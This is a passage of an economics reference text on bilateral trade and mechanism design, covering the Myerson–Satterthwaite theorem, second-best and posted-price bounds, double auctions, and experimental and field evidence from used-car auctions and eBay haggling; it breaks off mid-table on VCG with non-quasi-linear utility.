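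Jehiel, Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn, Moldovanu and William Zame went further in 2006. They required honesty to be best for each agent whatever the others know, as long as the others are honest. They showed that when agents' information has several dimensions and values are interdependent, the only rules without lotteries that meet this requirement for typical value functions always make the same decision. Giving up efficiency therefore does not let such a rule respond to what the agents know. Sushil Bikhchandani showed in the same year that the result does not extend to private goods, where each agent cares only about what it receives. It applies most directly to collective decisions, such as whether to build a bridge whose safety one resident understands better than another.

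### Traders who misjudge each other

An equilibrium requires each trader to predict correctly how the other will behave, and people in an unfamiliar negotiation often don't. *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (Rubbini, 2023) shows that exploiting such mistakes is harder for a designer than one might expect.

Rubbini considers theories in which agents may hold wrong expectations about each other but respond to them sensibly. In level-k reasoning, for example, each agent assumes that the others reason one step less than it does. The designer wants a mechanism that produces the same intended outcome under every set of expectations the theory allows. For a broad class of theories, that outcome must still be Bayesian incentive compatible, so the impossibility of efficient, budget-balanced trade follows as before.

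If every permitted set of expectations leads to the same outcome, agents who disagree about how the others will act still face the same consequences. A buyer who would do better with the outcome meant for a lower value can get it by acting as a buyer with that value would. The class includes every theory in which each type can expect at least one solution of the mechanism where it would not gain by imitating another type.

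Theories in which people overlook profitable lies, such as cursed equilibrium, fall outside the class. In cursed equilibrium, agents underestimate how much others' actions depend on what those others know. A designer facing such people may be able to achieve outcomes that are not incentive compatible. The designer also has more freedom when several outcomes are acceptable, because traders with different expectations may each count on a different one. Rubbini's extension of the theorem does not cover that case.

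## How much of the gains from trade must be lost?

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that a buyer and a seller will miss some worthwhile trades, and the size of the loss depends on how their values are distributed. If both values are uniform between 0 and 1, the best mechanism loses about a sixth of the gains from trade. Under the least favourable distributions it loses half. The loss is larger if the mechanism must also be strategy-proof. With two traders, a strategy-proof mechanism that needs no subsidy can lose nearly all the gains, although with many traders the loss is usually tiny.

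### The best mechanism for uniform values

With uniform values, the budget inequality requires the buyer's value to exceed the seller's by at least 1/2 on average among the pairs that trade. Pairs that differ by more than 1/2 therefore make room for pairs that differ by less. A trade's gain and its effect on the budget both depend only on this difference, so the designer should choose a cutoff $c$ and let every pair trade whose values differ by at least $c$. The average difference among these pairs is

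$$c + \frac{1-c}{3} ,$$

which equals 1/2 when $c = 1/4$. With a lower cutoff, the mechanism would need a subsidy.

Economists call this rule the second best, because it yields the largest gains from trade that any mechanism can achieve under the incentive, participation and budget constraints. The first best is what the traders would gain if everyone knew both values. The table compares both with a fixed price of 1/2.

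| Rule | Probability of trade | Average gain per trade | Expected gains | Share of first best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First best | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 100% |
| Second best | 9/32 | 1/2 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 75% |

The second best misses 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones and account for only 16% of the gains. The fixed price produces nearly as many trades but selects them less well. A seller with value 0.45 trades with a buyer with value 0.55, while a seller with value 0.1 does not trade with a buyer with value 0.45.

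The midway-price equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson published in 1983 already has this cutoff, so no designer has to impose it. Myerson and Satterthwaite concluded that no equilibrium of any other voluntary bargaining game does better when values are uniformly distributed. But the traders must have correct beliefs about each other and settle on this equilibrium rather than a worse one. *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) points out that this more complex mechanism gains only 9 percentage points over a fixed price.

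For many other distributions, Myerson and Satterthwaite found that the second best lets the traders deal when

$$b - a\,\frac{1-F_B(b)}{f_B(b)} \;\ge\; s + a\,\frac{F_S(s)}{f_S(s)} ,$$

where $a$ is a number between 0 and 1. The fractions measure how much a trade at those values adds to the rents of other possible types. Trade is efficient if $a = 0$, and the designer raises $a$ only until the mechanism no longer needs a subsidy. For uniform values this happens at $a = 1/3$, which gives the cutoff of 1/4. The formula works when both sides of the inequality rise with the traders' values, even at $a = 1$.

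### The worst case for any mechanism

Liu and colleagues proved in 2026 that the second best achieves at least half of the first best, whatever the two distributions are, as long as the values are independent and the average gain is finite, and that no larger share can be guaranteed. Earlier work had shown only that the worst-case share was between 31.7% and 73.6%.

In their worst cases, the seller usually values the good far more than the buyer does. Suppose that the buyer's value is nearly always close to 0. It exceeds $t$ with a small probability proportional to $t^{-0.9}$ for $t$ below 1, and the remaining probability is at exactly 1. The seller's value has the mirror-image distribution, so it is nearly always close to 1 but has a small chance of being exactly 0. We call a buyer with value 1 and a seller with value 0 extreme, and let the probability of meeting one shrink towards zero.

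A trade between two extreme traders yields a gain of 1 and adds 1 to the budget. It creates no rents, because there is no buyer with a higher value or seller with a lower value who could imitate them. If only one trader is extreme, the trade reduces the budget by 1/9 of its gain. A trade between two ordinary traders reduces the budget by more than its gain.

Measured in units of the expected gain from trades between two extreme traders, the first best consists of 1 unit from those trades, 18 units from trades with exactly one extreme trader, and about 0.7 units from the rest. Realising all 18 units would cost the budget 2 units, but only 1 is available, so the best mechanism realises half of them. It therefore secures 10 of the 19.7 units, or 50.7%. As the exponent moves from 0.9 towards 1, trades with exactly one extreme trader come to account for nearly all the gains, and the budget still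 pays for only half of them.

To prove that no case is worse, Liu and colleagues give the budget a price. Let $G(x)$ be the expected gains from a trading rule $x$, and let $\Lambda(x)$ be the average amount of money left after the traders have received their rents. The second best is then

$$\min_{\alpha \ge 0} \; \max_x \; \big[\, G(x) + \alpha\,\Lambda(x) \,\big] ,$$

where $x$ ranges over the rules under which a higher buyer's value or a lower seller's value never makes trade less likely. It is therefore enough to find, for every price $\alpha$, one rule whose score is at least half the first best. That rule may itself run a deficit.

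A rounding argument reduces the problem to whole-number values. If the seller's distribution is fixed, the score minus half the first best is a sum over the buyer's possible values, with each term weighted by the probability of that value. If no term is negative, the bound holds for every distribution of the buyer's value.

The rule that achieves this goes through the buyer's values from lowest to highest. Each value starts with the trading probabilities of the value below it. If its term is negative, the buyer also trades with more sellers, cheapest first, until the term reaches zero. Each added trade raises the rents of all buyers with higher values, which makes the later terms harder to satisfy. Most of the proof shows that the procedure never gets stuck. If it got stuck for some seller, removing one of that seller's possible values would give a shorter case in which it also got stuck,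 so there could be no shortest such case.

The guarantee improves when the designer knows more about the distributions. Liu, Qin and Wang (2026) prove in *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets* that the second best secures at least 72.5% of the gains if the buyer's distribution has a monotone hazard rate, meaning that the proportion of remaining buyers lost to a small price rise never falls as the price increases. Uniform distributions meet this condition. If each trader has only two possible values, the guarantee is 8/9. In the earlier example, where the seller's value is 0 or 0.9 and the buyer's is 0.1 or 1, the best mechanism always makes the large trade and makes each of the two small ones 62.5% of the time, which secures 94% of the gains.

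### Letting one trader make an offer

The second-best mechanism depends on both distributions. A much simpler procedure is to toss a coin and let the winner make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Only the trader who makes the offer needs beliefs about the other. With uniform values, a seller with value $s$ asks for $(1+s)/2$, and the expected gains are 1/8, the same as under a fixed price of 1/2.

Economists and computer scientists have studied this random-offer mechanism mainly because it gives a lower bound on the second best. A team led by Yuan Deng proved in 2022 that it always achieves at least 1/8.23 of the first best. Later analyses raised this guarantee to 1/3.15 (the 31.7% mentioned above), and *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) raised it to $1/\pi$. *The Power of Simple Mechanisms* (Bei, Wu and Zhou, 2026) raised it to the current figure of $1/e$,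 or 36.8%.

Their proof compares the first best with the profit of the trader who makes the offer. Bei and colleagues rank the buyer's possible values from highest to lowest and the seller's from lowest to highest, both on a scale from 0 to 1. They draw a random number $h$ between 0 and 1, then take the region of rank pairs where trade is efficient and scale it by $e^{-h}$ in one direction and $e^{-(1-h)}$ in the other, which always divides its area by $e$.

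The edge of the smaller region gives a price each seller could ask and a price each buyer could offer. If the seller's prices apply with probability $1-h$ and the buyer's with probability $h$, the average profit is exactly $1/e$ of the first best. Traders who choose their own offers earn at least as much, and the gains from trade are at least the profit of the trader who makes the offer.

Random offers do worse than the second best in some cases. Liu and colleagues cite examples by Shang and Chen in which random offers secure less than 43.7%, so the share they guarantee with one buyer and one seller lies between 36.8% and 43.7%.

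### Posted prices

All the mechanisms so far rely on someone's beliefs. A strategy-proof mechanism does not, but requiring one leaves the designer far fewer options. Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson showed in 1987 that any strategy-proof mechanism that balances its payments and never leaves a trader worse off is essentially a posted price, which each trader can accept or refuse, or a lottery over posted prices.

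In a strategy-proof mechanism without lotteries, each trader's price can depend only on the other trader's report. Budget balance requires the two prices to be equal whenever trade takes place.

Suppose two pairs trade, $(s, b)$ and $(s', b')$, where $s < s'$ and $b < b'$. The pair $(s, b')$ must trade too, because raising the buyer's value never stops a trade. Its buyer pays the same price as the buyer in $(s, b)$, and its seller receives the same price as the seller in $(s', b')$. These prices must be equal, so both original pairs trade at the same price. If $b > b'$, the pair $(s', b)$ links the prices in the same way.

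The expected gains from a posted price $p$ are

$$F_S(p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b-p,0)\big] + \big(1-F_B(p)\big)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(p-s,0)\big] .$$

Under a posted price, each side gains only if the other accepts. McAfee used this fact to show that a posted price secures at least a share of the first-best gains equal to the smaller of the two probabilities of acceptance. If the buyer's median value is above the seller's, any price between the medians therefore secures at least half. Kang and Vondrák found that when both values come from the same distribution, the best price is the mean, which also secures at least half. They suggest that this helps to explain dark pools, trading venues that match orders at a price taken from a public exchange.

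Without such conditions, posted prices guarantee no fixed share of the first best. Suppose that the buyer's value exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$ and the seller's is at most $t$ with probability $e^{t-n}$, for $t$ between 0 and some maximum $n$. Both traders then accept any given price in this range with probability $e^{-n}$, and the first best, which is the integral of this probability over all prices, is $n e^{-n}$. In the formula for the gains from a posted price, each of the two terms is less than $e^{-n}$ at any price. The best posted price therefore achieves less than $2/n$ of the first best, which is under 10% if $n = 20$. Choosing the price at random does no better than the best single price. The second best still achieves at least half of the first best in this example.

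More of the gains are lost when the traders have several options. *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2018) considers a seller with $M$ different goods, each with a price set in advance, and a buyer who wants only one. The traders must agree on which good to exchange. No strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee more than $1/M$ of the best gain that both would accept at those prices. Picking a good at random and asking both traders whether they agree achieves this bound.

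If the seller instead has $M$ units of one good and each extra unit is worth less to both traders than the one before, the guarantee is $1/(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1M)$. This is two thirds for two units and 48% for four.

### Gains from trade and total welfare

Posted prices look much better when measured by total welfare, the value of the object to whoever ends up with it. Welfare equals the gains from trade plus the seller's own value, so it includes value that exists without any trade. With uniform values, first-best welfare is 2/3, and a rule that forbids all trade achieves 1/2, or 75% of the first-best.

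In the example with $n = 20$, the seller's value averages about 19 and the first-best gains average only about 0.00000004. Any posted price therefore achieves almost all of the welfare but less than a tenth of the gains.

Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade*, proved that the best posted price always secures more than 73.8% of first-best welfare and that no higher share can be guaranteed. Tao Jiang, Minbo Gao and Shaowei Cai independently found the same figure. In the worst cases, the buyer's value is usually ordinary but has a tiny chance of being huge, and the seller's value usually falls in the same ordinary range. A low price excludes many sellers and so risks losing a huge gain, while a high price excludes the buyer whenever their value is ordinary.

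Lin and colleagues also related the two measures. If the first-best gains are as large as the seller's average value, the best posted price secures at least 54% of the gains. If they are a tenth as large, the guarantee falls to 36%, and if they are a hundredth as large, to 26%. The guarantee tends to zero as the gains shrink relative to the object's value. McAfee had already noticed that the proportional loss tends to be greatest when the potential gains are smallest.

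The table compares the two measures. Babaioff and colleagues report the worst-case welfare figure for the second best.

| Rule | Gains, uniform values | Welfare, uniform values | Gains, worst case | Welfare, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Best posted price | 75% | 94% | 0% | 73.8% |
| Second best | 84% | 96% | 50% | 88.8% |

Some mechanisms fall between the last two rows. *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (Dobzinski and Shaulker, 2026) gives one in which the buyer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, subject to a reserve price that the designer sets. It secures at least 74.6% of the welfare. Honesty is a dominant strategy for the seller but not for the buyer.

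A high welfare figure is reassuring if the concern is a large loss from the object ending up with the wrong person. Welfare is a poor measure of how well a mechanism helps people trade, and the gains from trade are a better one.

### What burning money adds

The reduction to posted prices assumes that the seller receives everything the buyer pays. Babaioff and colleagues asked whether the traders could do better if the mechanism burned some of the money. Burning money does not help under Bayesian incentive compatibility, because the designer can always return the money on average without changing anyone's incentives. It also does not help strategy-proof mechanisms without lotteries, but strategy-proof lotteries that burn money can do far better than posted prices.

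Suppose a seller with value 0.05 may meet a buyer with value 0.45, and a seller with value 0.55 may meet a buyer with value 0.95. No single price is acceptable to both pairs, so under any lottery over posted prices their probabilities of trading add up to at most 1. Another mechanism lets each pair trade with probability 0.9, and if the seller with value 0.05 meets the buyer with value 0.95, they trade for certain.

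Strategy-proofness then determines what the buyer in the last pair pays and what the seller receives. The buyer could get a 0.9 chance of trading by reporting 0.45, so he pays a price of 0.45 for that 0.9 chance and 0.95 for the remaining 0.1, which averages 0.5. The seller could get the same chance by reporting 0.55, so she receives a price of 0.55 for that 0.9 chance and 0.05 for the remaining 0.1, which also averages 0.5. If every pair traded for certain, the mechanism would collect 0.45 from the buyer and owe the seller 0.55.

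However, the two closer pairs lose their whole gain. When the traders with values 0.05 and 0.45 deal, the buyer pays 0.45 and the seller receives 0.05. Babaioff and colleagues solve this by linking many such steps in a chain. Traders at least two steps apart then keep more than half of their gain, and under suitable distributions nearly all the possible gains come from such pairs. The traders' gains can exceed those under any posted price by an arbitrarily large factor.

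Even so, no strategy-proof mechanism that burns money can guarantee a constant share of the first best. If most of the gains come from many pairs that each gain little, the mechanism must give those pairs a good chance of trading. To stay within its budget, it must then give pairs that gain more an even better chance. Repeating this for larger and larger gains would eventually require a probability above 1.

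### Many traders

These losses shrink when traders compete. In a double auction, several buyers and sellers of identical items submit bids at the same time. According to Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, the best-known strategy-proof version, which McAfee published in 1992, gives up exact efficiency to keep the other desirable properties.

Suppose that three buyers value an item at 9, 6 and 5, and three sellers value theirs at 2, 5 and 8. Efficiency requires two trades, 9 with 2 and 6 with 5, for a total gain of $7 + 1 = 8$. The auction first tries the price midway between the values of the next buyer and seller in line, $(5+8)/2 = 6.5$. If the buyer at 6 and the seller at 5 would both accept this price, both efficient trades would take place at it.

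Here the buyer with value 6 would refuse to pay 6.5, so the auction excludes that buyer and the seller with value 5, and uses their bids as prices. The buyer with value 9 pays 6, the seller with value 2 receives 5, and the auctioneer keeps the difference of 1. The gains from trade are 7 out of a possible 8, and the traders keep 6 of the 7.

Nobody who trades can influence the price they face. The buyer with value 6 could get an item by bidding 7, but would then pay 6.5. If that buyer's value were 7, both trades would take place at 6.5 and no gains from trade would be lost.

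The auction never loses more than the least valuable efficient trade. If there are $k$ efficient trades, that one provides at most $1/k$ of the total gains, and usually much less. With 100 buyers and 100 sellers whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, the efficient trades produce total gains of about 25 and the least valuable one produces about 0.015, so the auction loses less than 0.1% of the gains.

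Ordinary double auctions, in which every trade takes place at one price that balances supply and demand, are not strategy-proof, but they also become nearly efficient as they grow. In 1994, Aldo Rustichini, Mark Satterthwaite and Steven Williams proved that in the version of the midway-price game with $m$ buyers and $m$ sellers, traders misstate their values by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as $1/m$, and the lost share of the gains shrinks at least as fast as $1/m^2$. Their result excludes equilibria in which nobody makes a serious offer.

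John Roberts and Andrew Postlewaite had shown in 1976 that the benefit of lying also tends to vanish in large exchange economies. In the earlier market for goods $x$ and $y$, an agent with a true value of 0.5 could raise its utility from 0.5 to 0.63 by reporting 0.8. If there are ten agents of each kind instead of one and the others are honest, that agent's best report is about 0.525, which raises its utility only to 0.5006. The market-clearing rule is still not strategy-proof, but few people would bother to work out a lie that gains them so little.

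By contrast, Barberà and Jackson's strategy-proof rules, which set the possible prices in advance, remain inefficient no matter how large the economy is. Roberts and Postlewaite let the price respond to the reports and accept a small incentive to lie.

Having many traders reduces the share of gains lost only if the traders can compete with one another. A hundred buyer–seller pairs who can trade only within their own pair lose the same share as one such pair. Liu, Qin and Wang's work on matching markets confirms that the second best still achieves at least half of the first-best gains, however trading links are restricted.

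For public projects, a larger group can increase the loss. In Mailath and Postlewaite's model, each resident must agree to contribute, and the cost rises in proportion to the group's size. As the group grows, each resident's report becomes less likely to decide whether the project goes ahead, so residents have less reason to admit that they value it. The probability that they fund a worthwhile project tends to zero.

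## How much is lost in real bargaining?

The second best is the most that traders can achieve if each cares only about their own money and both play an equilibrium. Real negotiators may do worse, because they use a poor procedure or settle on a bad equilibrium. They may also do better, if they are more honest than the theory assumes. In laboratory experiments, people who can talk before they bid do better than the second best. Professional car dealers do worse and lose about a fifth of the possible gains, but the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem accounts for only a small part of that loss.

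### Sealed bids in the laboratory

In a bargaining experiment, the experimenter assigns each subject a value, then pays the buyer that value minus the price and the seller the price minus the seller's value. The experimenter therefore knows exactly which trades were worthwhile, something an observer of real negotiations never knows.

Radner and Schotter (1989), in *The sealed-bid mechanism*, ran eight experiments on the midway-price game, in which each side submits one bid without seeing the other's. Subjects captured a large portion of the gains from trade. The game has many equilibria, but the bids broadly followed the linear one, which is the second best when values are uniform. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) reports two more experiments, with 50 rounds of bargaining, in settings where the equilibrium calls for heavy misstatement of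 values. The bids again agreed well with the theory.

People do less well when the best equilibrium is harder to find. *(In)efficiency in private value bargaining with naive players* (Possajennikov and Saran, 2023) uses a game in which the seller's value is 10 or 70 and the buyer's is 30 or 90, all equally likely. The gaps between these values make full efficiency possible despite the incentive constraints. In the efficient equilibrium, the seller with value 10 and the buyer with value 30 both name 30, the seller with value 70 and the buyer with value 90 both name 70, and every worthwhile trade takes place. The subjects, who met a new partner each round, did not settle on this equilibrium. Most of them shaded their bids and adjusted them according to what had worked before. Since full efficiency was possible, the whole loss came from how people played.

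Possajennikov and Saran also replaced some partners with computers that always bid their true values. In theory this destroys the efficient equilibrium, because a buyer with value 30 would rather bid 10 and pay less to an honest seller. In the experiment efficiency did not fall, and the human subjects shaded their bids about as much as before.

### Talking before bidding

In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (2002), Valley, Thompson and colleagues let buyers and sellers communicate before bidding. These pairs did better than any equilibrium allows, especially when they talked face to face. Successful pairs agreed on a single price that reflected both values, and then both bid it. For example, a seller with value 0.6 and a buyer with value 0.7 could agree on 0.65, a trade they would miss in the linear equilibrium.

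McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman (2003), in *Dyadic processes of disclosure and reciprocity in bargaining with communication*, compared bargaining face to face, by written message and without communication. Communication helped people do better than economic theory predicts. The researchers attribute this to disclosure and reciprocity, in which one side reveals its value and the other responds in kind.

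These results are consistent with the theorem. By the revelation principle, a conversation before the bidding is part of the game, so selfish traders who play an equilibrium still cannot beat the second best. The subjects must therefore have departed from one of the theorem's assumptions. Some people dislike lying, some care about what the other side earns, and some may be unable to lie convincingly face to face.

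Even a modest dislike of lying would be enough to make bargaining efficient. Suppose that values are uniform between 0 and 1, and that the price is midway between the two reports. Against an honest seller, a buyer with value $b$ gains $b^2/4$ on average by telling the truth and $b^2/3$ with the best possible lie. Lying therefore gains the buyer an extra $b^2/12$, which is never more than 1/12, and the same limit applies to the seller by symmetry. If both traders would pay more than 1/12 to avoid telling a lie, honesty is an equilibrium and they make every worthwhile trade.

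The same calculation suggests why laboratory results may not carry over to large deals. A trader needs to value honesty at only \$1 if the object could be worth up to \$12, but at \$1,000 if it could be worth up to \$12,000, and few professional dealers are likely to value honesty that much.

Bargainers also don't generally bid honestly, even when little is at stake. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* reports that people persist in shading their bids even when this is a dominated strategy, meaning that another bid would never earn them less and would sometimes earn them more. Comola and Fafchamps (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on Covert Bargaining Markets*, studied a laboratory market where players could hide the size of their bids from each other. This bargaining doubled efficiency compared with a market without bargaining, but some gains were still lost because buyers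 bargained harder than sellers and some players held out for too large a share.

### Measuring values in the used-car trade

Outside the laboratory, a researcher sees offers and prices but has to infer the buyer's and seller's values. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, inferred them for American wholesale used-car auctions, where dealers buy from other dealers and from institutions such as banks and rental companies. The data cover about 265,000 attempts to sell a car at six auction houses between January 2007 and March 2010.

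Each sale starts with an auction. The seller sets a secret reserve price, and the auctioneer raises the price until one bidder remains. If the final price is below the reserve, the auction house telephones the seller, who can accept that price, walk away or make a counteroffer. After a counteroffer, the auction house carries offers between the seller and the bidder until one of them accepts or gives up.

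The buyers' values can be estimated from the auction prices. A bidder does best to stay in until the price reaches the bidder's own value, so the auction stops at the second-highest bidder's value. Larsen adjusted the prices for the features of each car, including those that the traders could see but the data do not record. The distribution of the adjusted prices then gives the distribution of buyers' values.

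For the sellers, Larsen could find only a range for the distribution of values. A seller who accepts \$6,000 must value the car at \$6,000 or less, and one who walks away must value it at \$6,000 or more. A seller who makes a counteroffer could be in either group. The share of sellers who value the car at or below a given price is therefore at least the share who accept that price and at most the share who don't walk away. For a price \$1,000 below what a car's features would predict, the range is 56% to 80%.

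Larsen inferred how high the buyer's value must be for a deal from how often a sale follows each combination of reserve price and auction price. By the revelation principle, this is enough to describe the bargaining as a direct mechanism and compare it with the first best and the second best, without working out which equilibrium the traders were playing. The table gives the results for cars sold by dealers.

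| Rule | Average gains per negotiation | Probability of trade |
|---|---|---|
| First best | \$2,442–5,045 | 82–87% |
| Second best | \$2,397–5,029 | 70–83% |
| Single take-it-or-leave-it offer by the seller | \$2,344–4,999 | 63–80% |
| Single take-it-or-leave-it offer by the buyer | \$1,776–4,332 | 27–61% |
| Actual bargaining | \$1,993–3,933 | 65% |

The ranges are wide because the sellers' values are uncertain, but the differences between the rules are easier to estimate. The second best falls only \$9–59 short of the first best, at most about 2% of the gains. Actual bargaining falls a further \$377–1,123 short of the second best. The total loss is 17–23% of the first-best gains for cars sold by dealers and 12–20% for cars sold by the large institutions.

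The unavoidable loss from private information is small here because the two sides' values overlap much less than in the uniform example. Most sellers value the car well below what most buyers would pay. Trade is still 3–13 percentage points less likely under the second best than under the first best, but the buyer's and seller's values are close together in the missed trades.

### What the procedure wastes

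About 35% of the dealers' negotiations fail, and in roughly half to two thirds of these failures the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. Larsen estimates that bargaining would lose more, 39–45% of the gains from trade, if the seller faced a buyer chosen at random instead of the auction's highest bidder, although the second best would still be nearly as good as the first best.

A simpler procedure, in which the seller makes one final offer, might do better and would bring the gains close to the second best. But the seller would have to know how buyers' values are distributed and refuse to negotiate further, and buyers would gain at most \$649 on average instead of more than \$800. An auction house that needs to attract buyers as well as sellers may prefer the present system.

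Larsen offers several explanations for the shortfall. The traders may be playing a bad equilibrium, or alternating offers may be wasteful even in the best equilibrium. The second best may also be an unrealistic target, because reaching it requires everyone, including the designer, to know how both sides' values are distributed. In that case, part of the apparent waste comes from having rules that people can understand and use. Private information still matters under each explanation, because many of these obstacles might disappear if the traders knew each other's values.

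How a negotiation is run affects whether it ends in a deal. *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, by Larsen, Lu and Zhang, compared the auction-house employees who relay offers by telephone. The best were 22% more likely to close a deal than the worst, and they did it by helping the two sides agree faster rather than by pressing them to continue when they disagreed.

The estimates depend on several assumptions. Larsen assumes that the traders' values are independent after accounting for what both can see about the car. If sellers knew about hidden defects, some failed negotiations would be instances of Akerlof's problem. Larsen thinks this effect is small, because the auction houses require sellers to disclose information and the sellers usually have not driven the cars. He also assumes that all the dealers' negotiations follow the same equilibrium. Changing the assumptions about the number of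 bidders hardly affects the estimated loss.

If a negotiation fails, the car may still be sold later. Larsen's values already include what each trader expects from trying again, so the figures measure what a pair loses by failing to agree now. They do not show how those prospects would change if every negotiation became more efficient.

Few other field estimates exist to compare with these. Larsen cites one by Ambrus, Chaney and Salitsky, who studied ransom negotiations for Spaniards held captive by North African pirates. They estimated a loss of 14%, using a model in which only one side has private information.

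### Haggling on eBay

Unlike car dealers, most people who haggle on eBay do not negotiate for a living. Backus, Blake, Larsen and Tadelis (2020) assembled data on offers made on the American site between June 2012 and May 2013, and found patterns that fit both private information and limits on people's reasoning. Freyberger and Larsen (2025) used part of these data in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* to estimate how many worthwhile trades the bargainers missed.

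The sample contains 12,012 negotiations over 36 products, such as particular models of phone. The seller posts a list price, a buyer makes an offer, and each side can make up to three offers. Only 30% of the negotiations ended in a sale. In those that failed, the buyer's best offer averaged 64% of the list price and the seller's lowest price averaged 98%.

This setting has no auction to reveal the buyers' values. Suppose we assume only that nobody accepts a price that would leave them worse off, or walks away from one that would benefit them. We can then infer almost nothing from the data, because trade could have been worthwhile in all of the failed negotiations or in none of them.

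Freyberger and Larsen therefore add assumptions about what offers reveal. Suppose two sellers list the same product at \$300. One buyer offers \$200 and reaches a deal, while another offers \$290 and does not. Their preferred assumptions imply that the second pair could have gained from trading too. For one popular phone, 27.6% of negotiations ended in a sale, but at least 50.8% would have if every mutually beneficial trade had taken place. The bargainers missed at least 46% of the worthwhile trades. For the median product the figure is at least 37%, and it ranges from 18% to 54% across products.

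These figures are sensitive to the assumptions. If a higher offer only makes a worthwhile trade more likely, the minimum for the phone drops to about the actual sales rate, and the evidence of inefficiency disappears. If sellers with higher list prices always have higher values, the minimum rises to 88.9%, but the data contradict that assumption. The estimates also changed between drafts. An earlier version of *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* put the median at 43%, and Freyberger and Larsen's December 2023 draft put it at 35%.

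The eBay study compares bargaining only with the first best, so it cannot separate unavoidable losses from waste. It also counts missed trades without measuring their value. The second best misses 44% of worthwhile trades in the uniform example, so the study's 37% figure could come from bargaining that is as good as any mechanism allows, or from very wasteful bargaining over items on which the two sides' values hardly overlap. On the same measure, the car dealers missed 21–26% of worthwhile trades.

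Freyberger and Larsen also looked for conditions that lower the minimum share of missed trades. It was 30% when sellers had told eBay in advance to accept or reject certain offers automatically, and 36% when they had not. It was 36% for experienced buyers and 31% for inexperienced ones. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the true shares may be well above the minimums, and sellers who use the automatic feature may be keener to sell anyway. Laboratory studies would lead one to expect fewer missed trades when the two sides exchange messages, but the evidence for this was weaker. The minimum was 35% with messages and 39% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and only two products had enough negotiations with messages to make the comparison.

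## Which strategy-proof mechanisms survive without quasi-linear utility?

Suppose a group must choose among decisions $a$, $b$ and $c$. Agent 1's utility is $10 - z$ under $a$, $6 - 2z$ under $b$ and $-z$ under $c$, where $z$ is the agent's payment. This utility is not quasi-linear, because a unit of money matters twice as much to the agent under $b$ as under $a$, perhaps since $b$ would leave it poorer. The agent would pay up to 10 for $a$, or up to 3 for $b$, rather than have $c$ for free.

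Agent 2 has quasi-linear utility and values $a$ at 0 and both $b$ and $c$ at 5. If the VCG mechanism treats 10, 3 and 0 as agent 1's values for $a$, $b$ and $c$, the total values are 10, 8 and 5. The mechanism picks $a$ and charges agent 1 the 5 that agent 2 loses, which leaves agent 1 with a utility of 5. But agent 1 can do better by claiming that it would pay only 7 for $a$. The mechanism then picks $b$ and charges agent 1 nothing, which gives agent 1 a utility of 6.

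Agent 1 will pay $4 + z$ more for $a$ than for $b$ when $b$ costs $z$. The difference is 4 if $b$ is free and 7 only if $b$ costs 3. VCG fails here because it assumes the difference is always 7.

### The parallel condition

Ma and colleagues showed that mechanisms like VCG need this extra amount to be constant. Let $p_{i,a}$ be the most that agent $i$ would pay for $a$ rather than have its least favourite decision for nothing. They call the agent's type parallel if, whenever it likes $a$ at least as much as $b$ at no charge,

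$$u_{i,a}\big(z + p_{i,a} - p_{i,b}\big) = u_{i,b}(z) \quad \text{for every } z \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } p_{i,b} .$$

However much the agent has to pay for $b$, it will then pay the same amount more for $a$.

Every quasi-linear type is parallel, and so are some types that are not quasi-linear. For example, an agent with utility $\ln(11 - z)$ under $a$, $\ln(7 - z)$ under $b$ and $\ln(1 - z)$ under $c$ is risk-averse, and each extra unit of payment lowers its utility by more the worse off it already is. Yet it is always willing to pay up to 4 more for $a$ than for $b$.

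The condition does not restrict utility outside the range of payments that an agent might accept. For example, an agent that must borrow at a very high interest rate to pay more than 12 can still have a parallel type if it would never agree to pay more than 10. With only two decisions, every type is parallel, because within this range an agent never pays anything for its least favourite decision.

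For parallel types, Ma and colleagues define generalised VCG mechanisms, which pick the decision with the highest value of

$$\sum_i k_i\, p_{i,a} + C_a ,$$

where $k_i$ and $C_a$ are the weights and bonuses of Roberts' theorem. These mechanisms are affine maximisers, with the amounts that agents would pay in place of their values. The payments follow the same pattern as before, and the cheapest decision always costs an agent nothing. A parallel agent facing such charges likes best the decision for which $p_{i,a}$ exceeds the charge by the most, so honesty is its best policy for the same reason as under quasi-linear utility.

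Ma and colleagues also extended Roberts' theorem to parallel types. Suppose there are at least three decisions, the mechanism can pick each of them and uses no lotteries, and agents may be willing to pay any amounts. Then the generalised VCG mechanisms are the only strategy-proof ones that never pay the agents and are individually rational, meaning here that no agent ends up worse off than it would be with its least favourite decision at no charge.

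### Adding a single type

Even a small departure from the parallel condition rules out these mechanisms. Suppose every agent may have any quasi-linear type, and all but possibly one may also have at least one non-parallel type. Ma and colleagues proved that only fixed-price dictatorships then meet all the requirements. In these, one agent chooses its favourite decision from a price list that the designer sets in advance, such as 2 for $a$ and nothing for $b$ or $c$.

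The opening example shows why. Suppose a mechanism gives both agents equal weight, with no bonuses, whenever both have quasi-linear types. Agent 1's charges depend only on agent 2's report, so agent 1 must face the usual VCG charges even if it has the type in the example. Strategy-proofness then requires the mechanism to pick whatever agent 1 likes best at those charges. The table lists the results for two types of agent 2.

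| Agent 2's values for $a, b, c$ | Agent 1's charges | Agent 1's utilities | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
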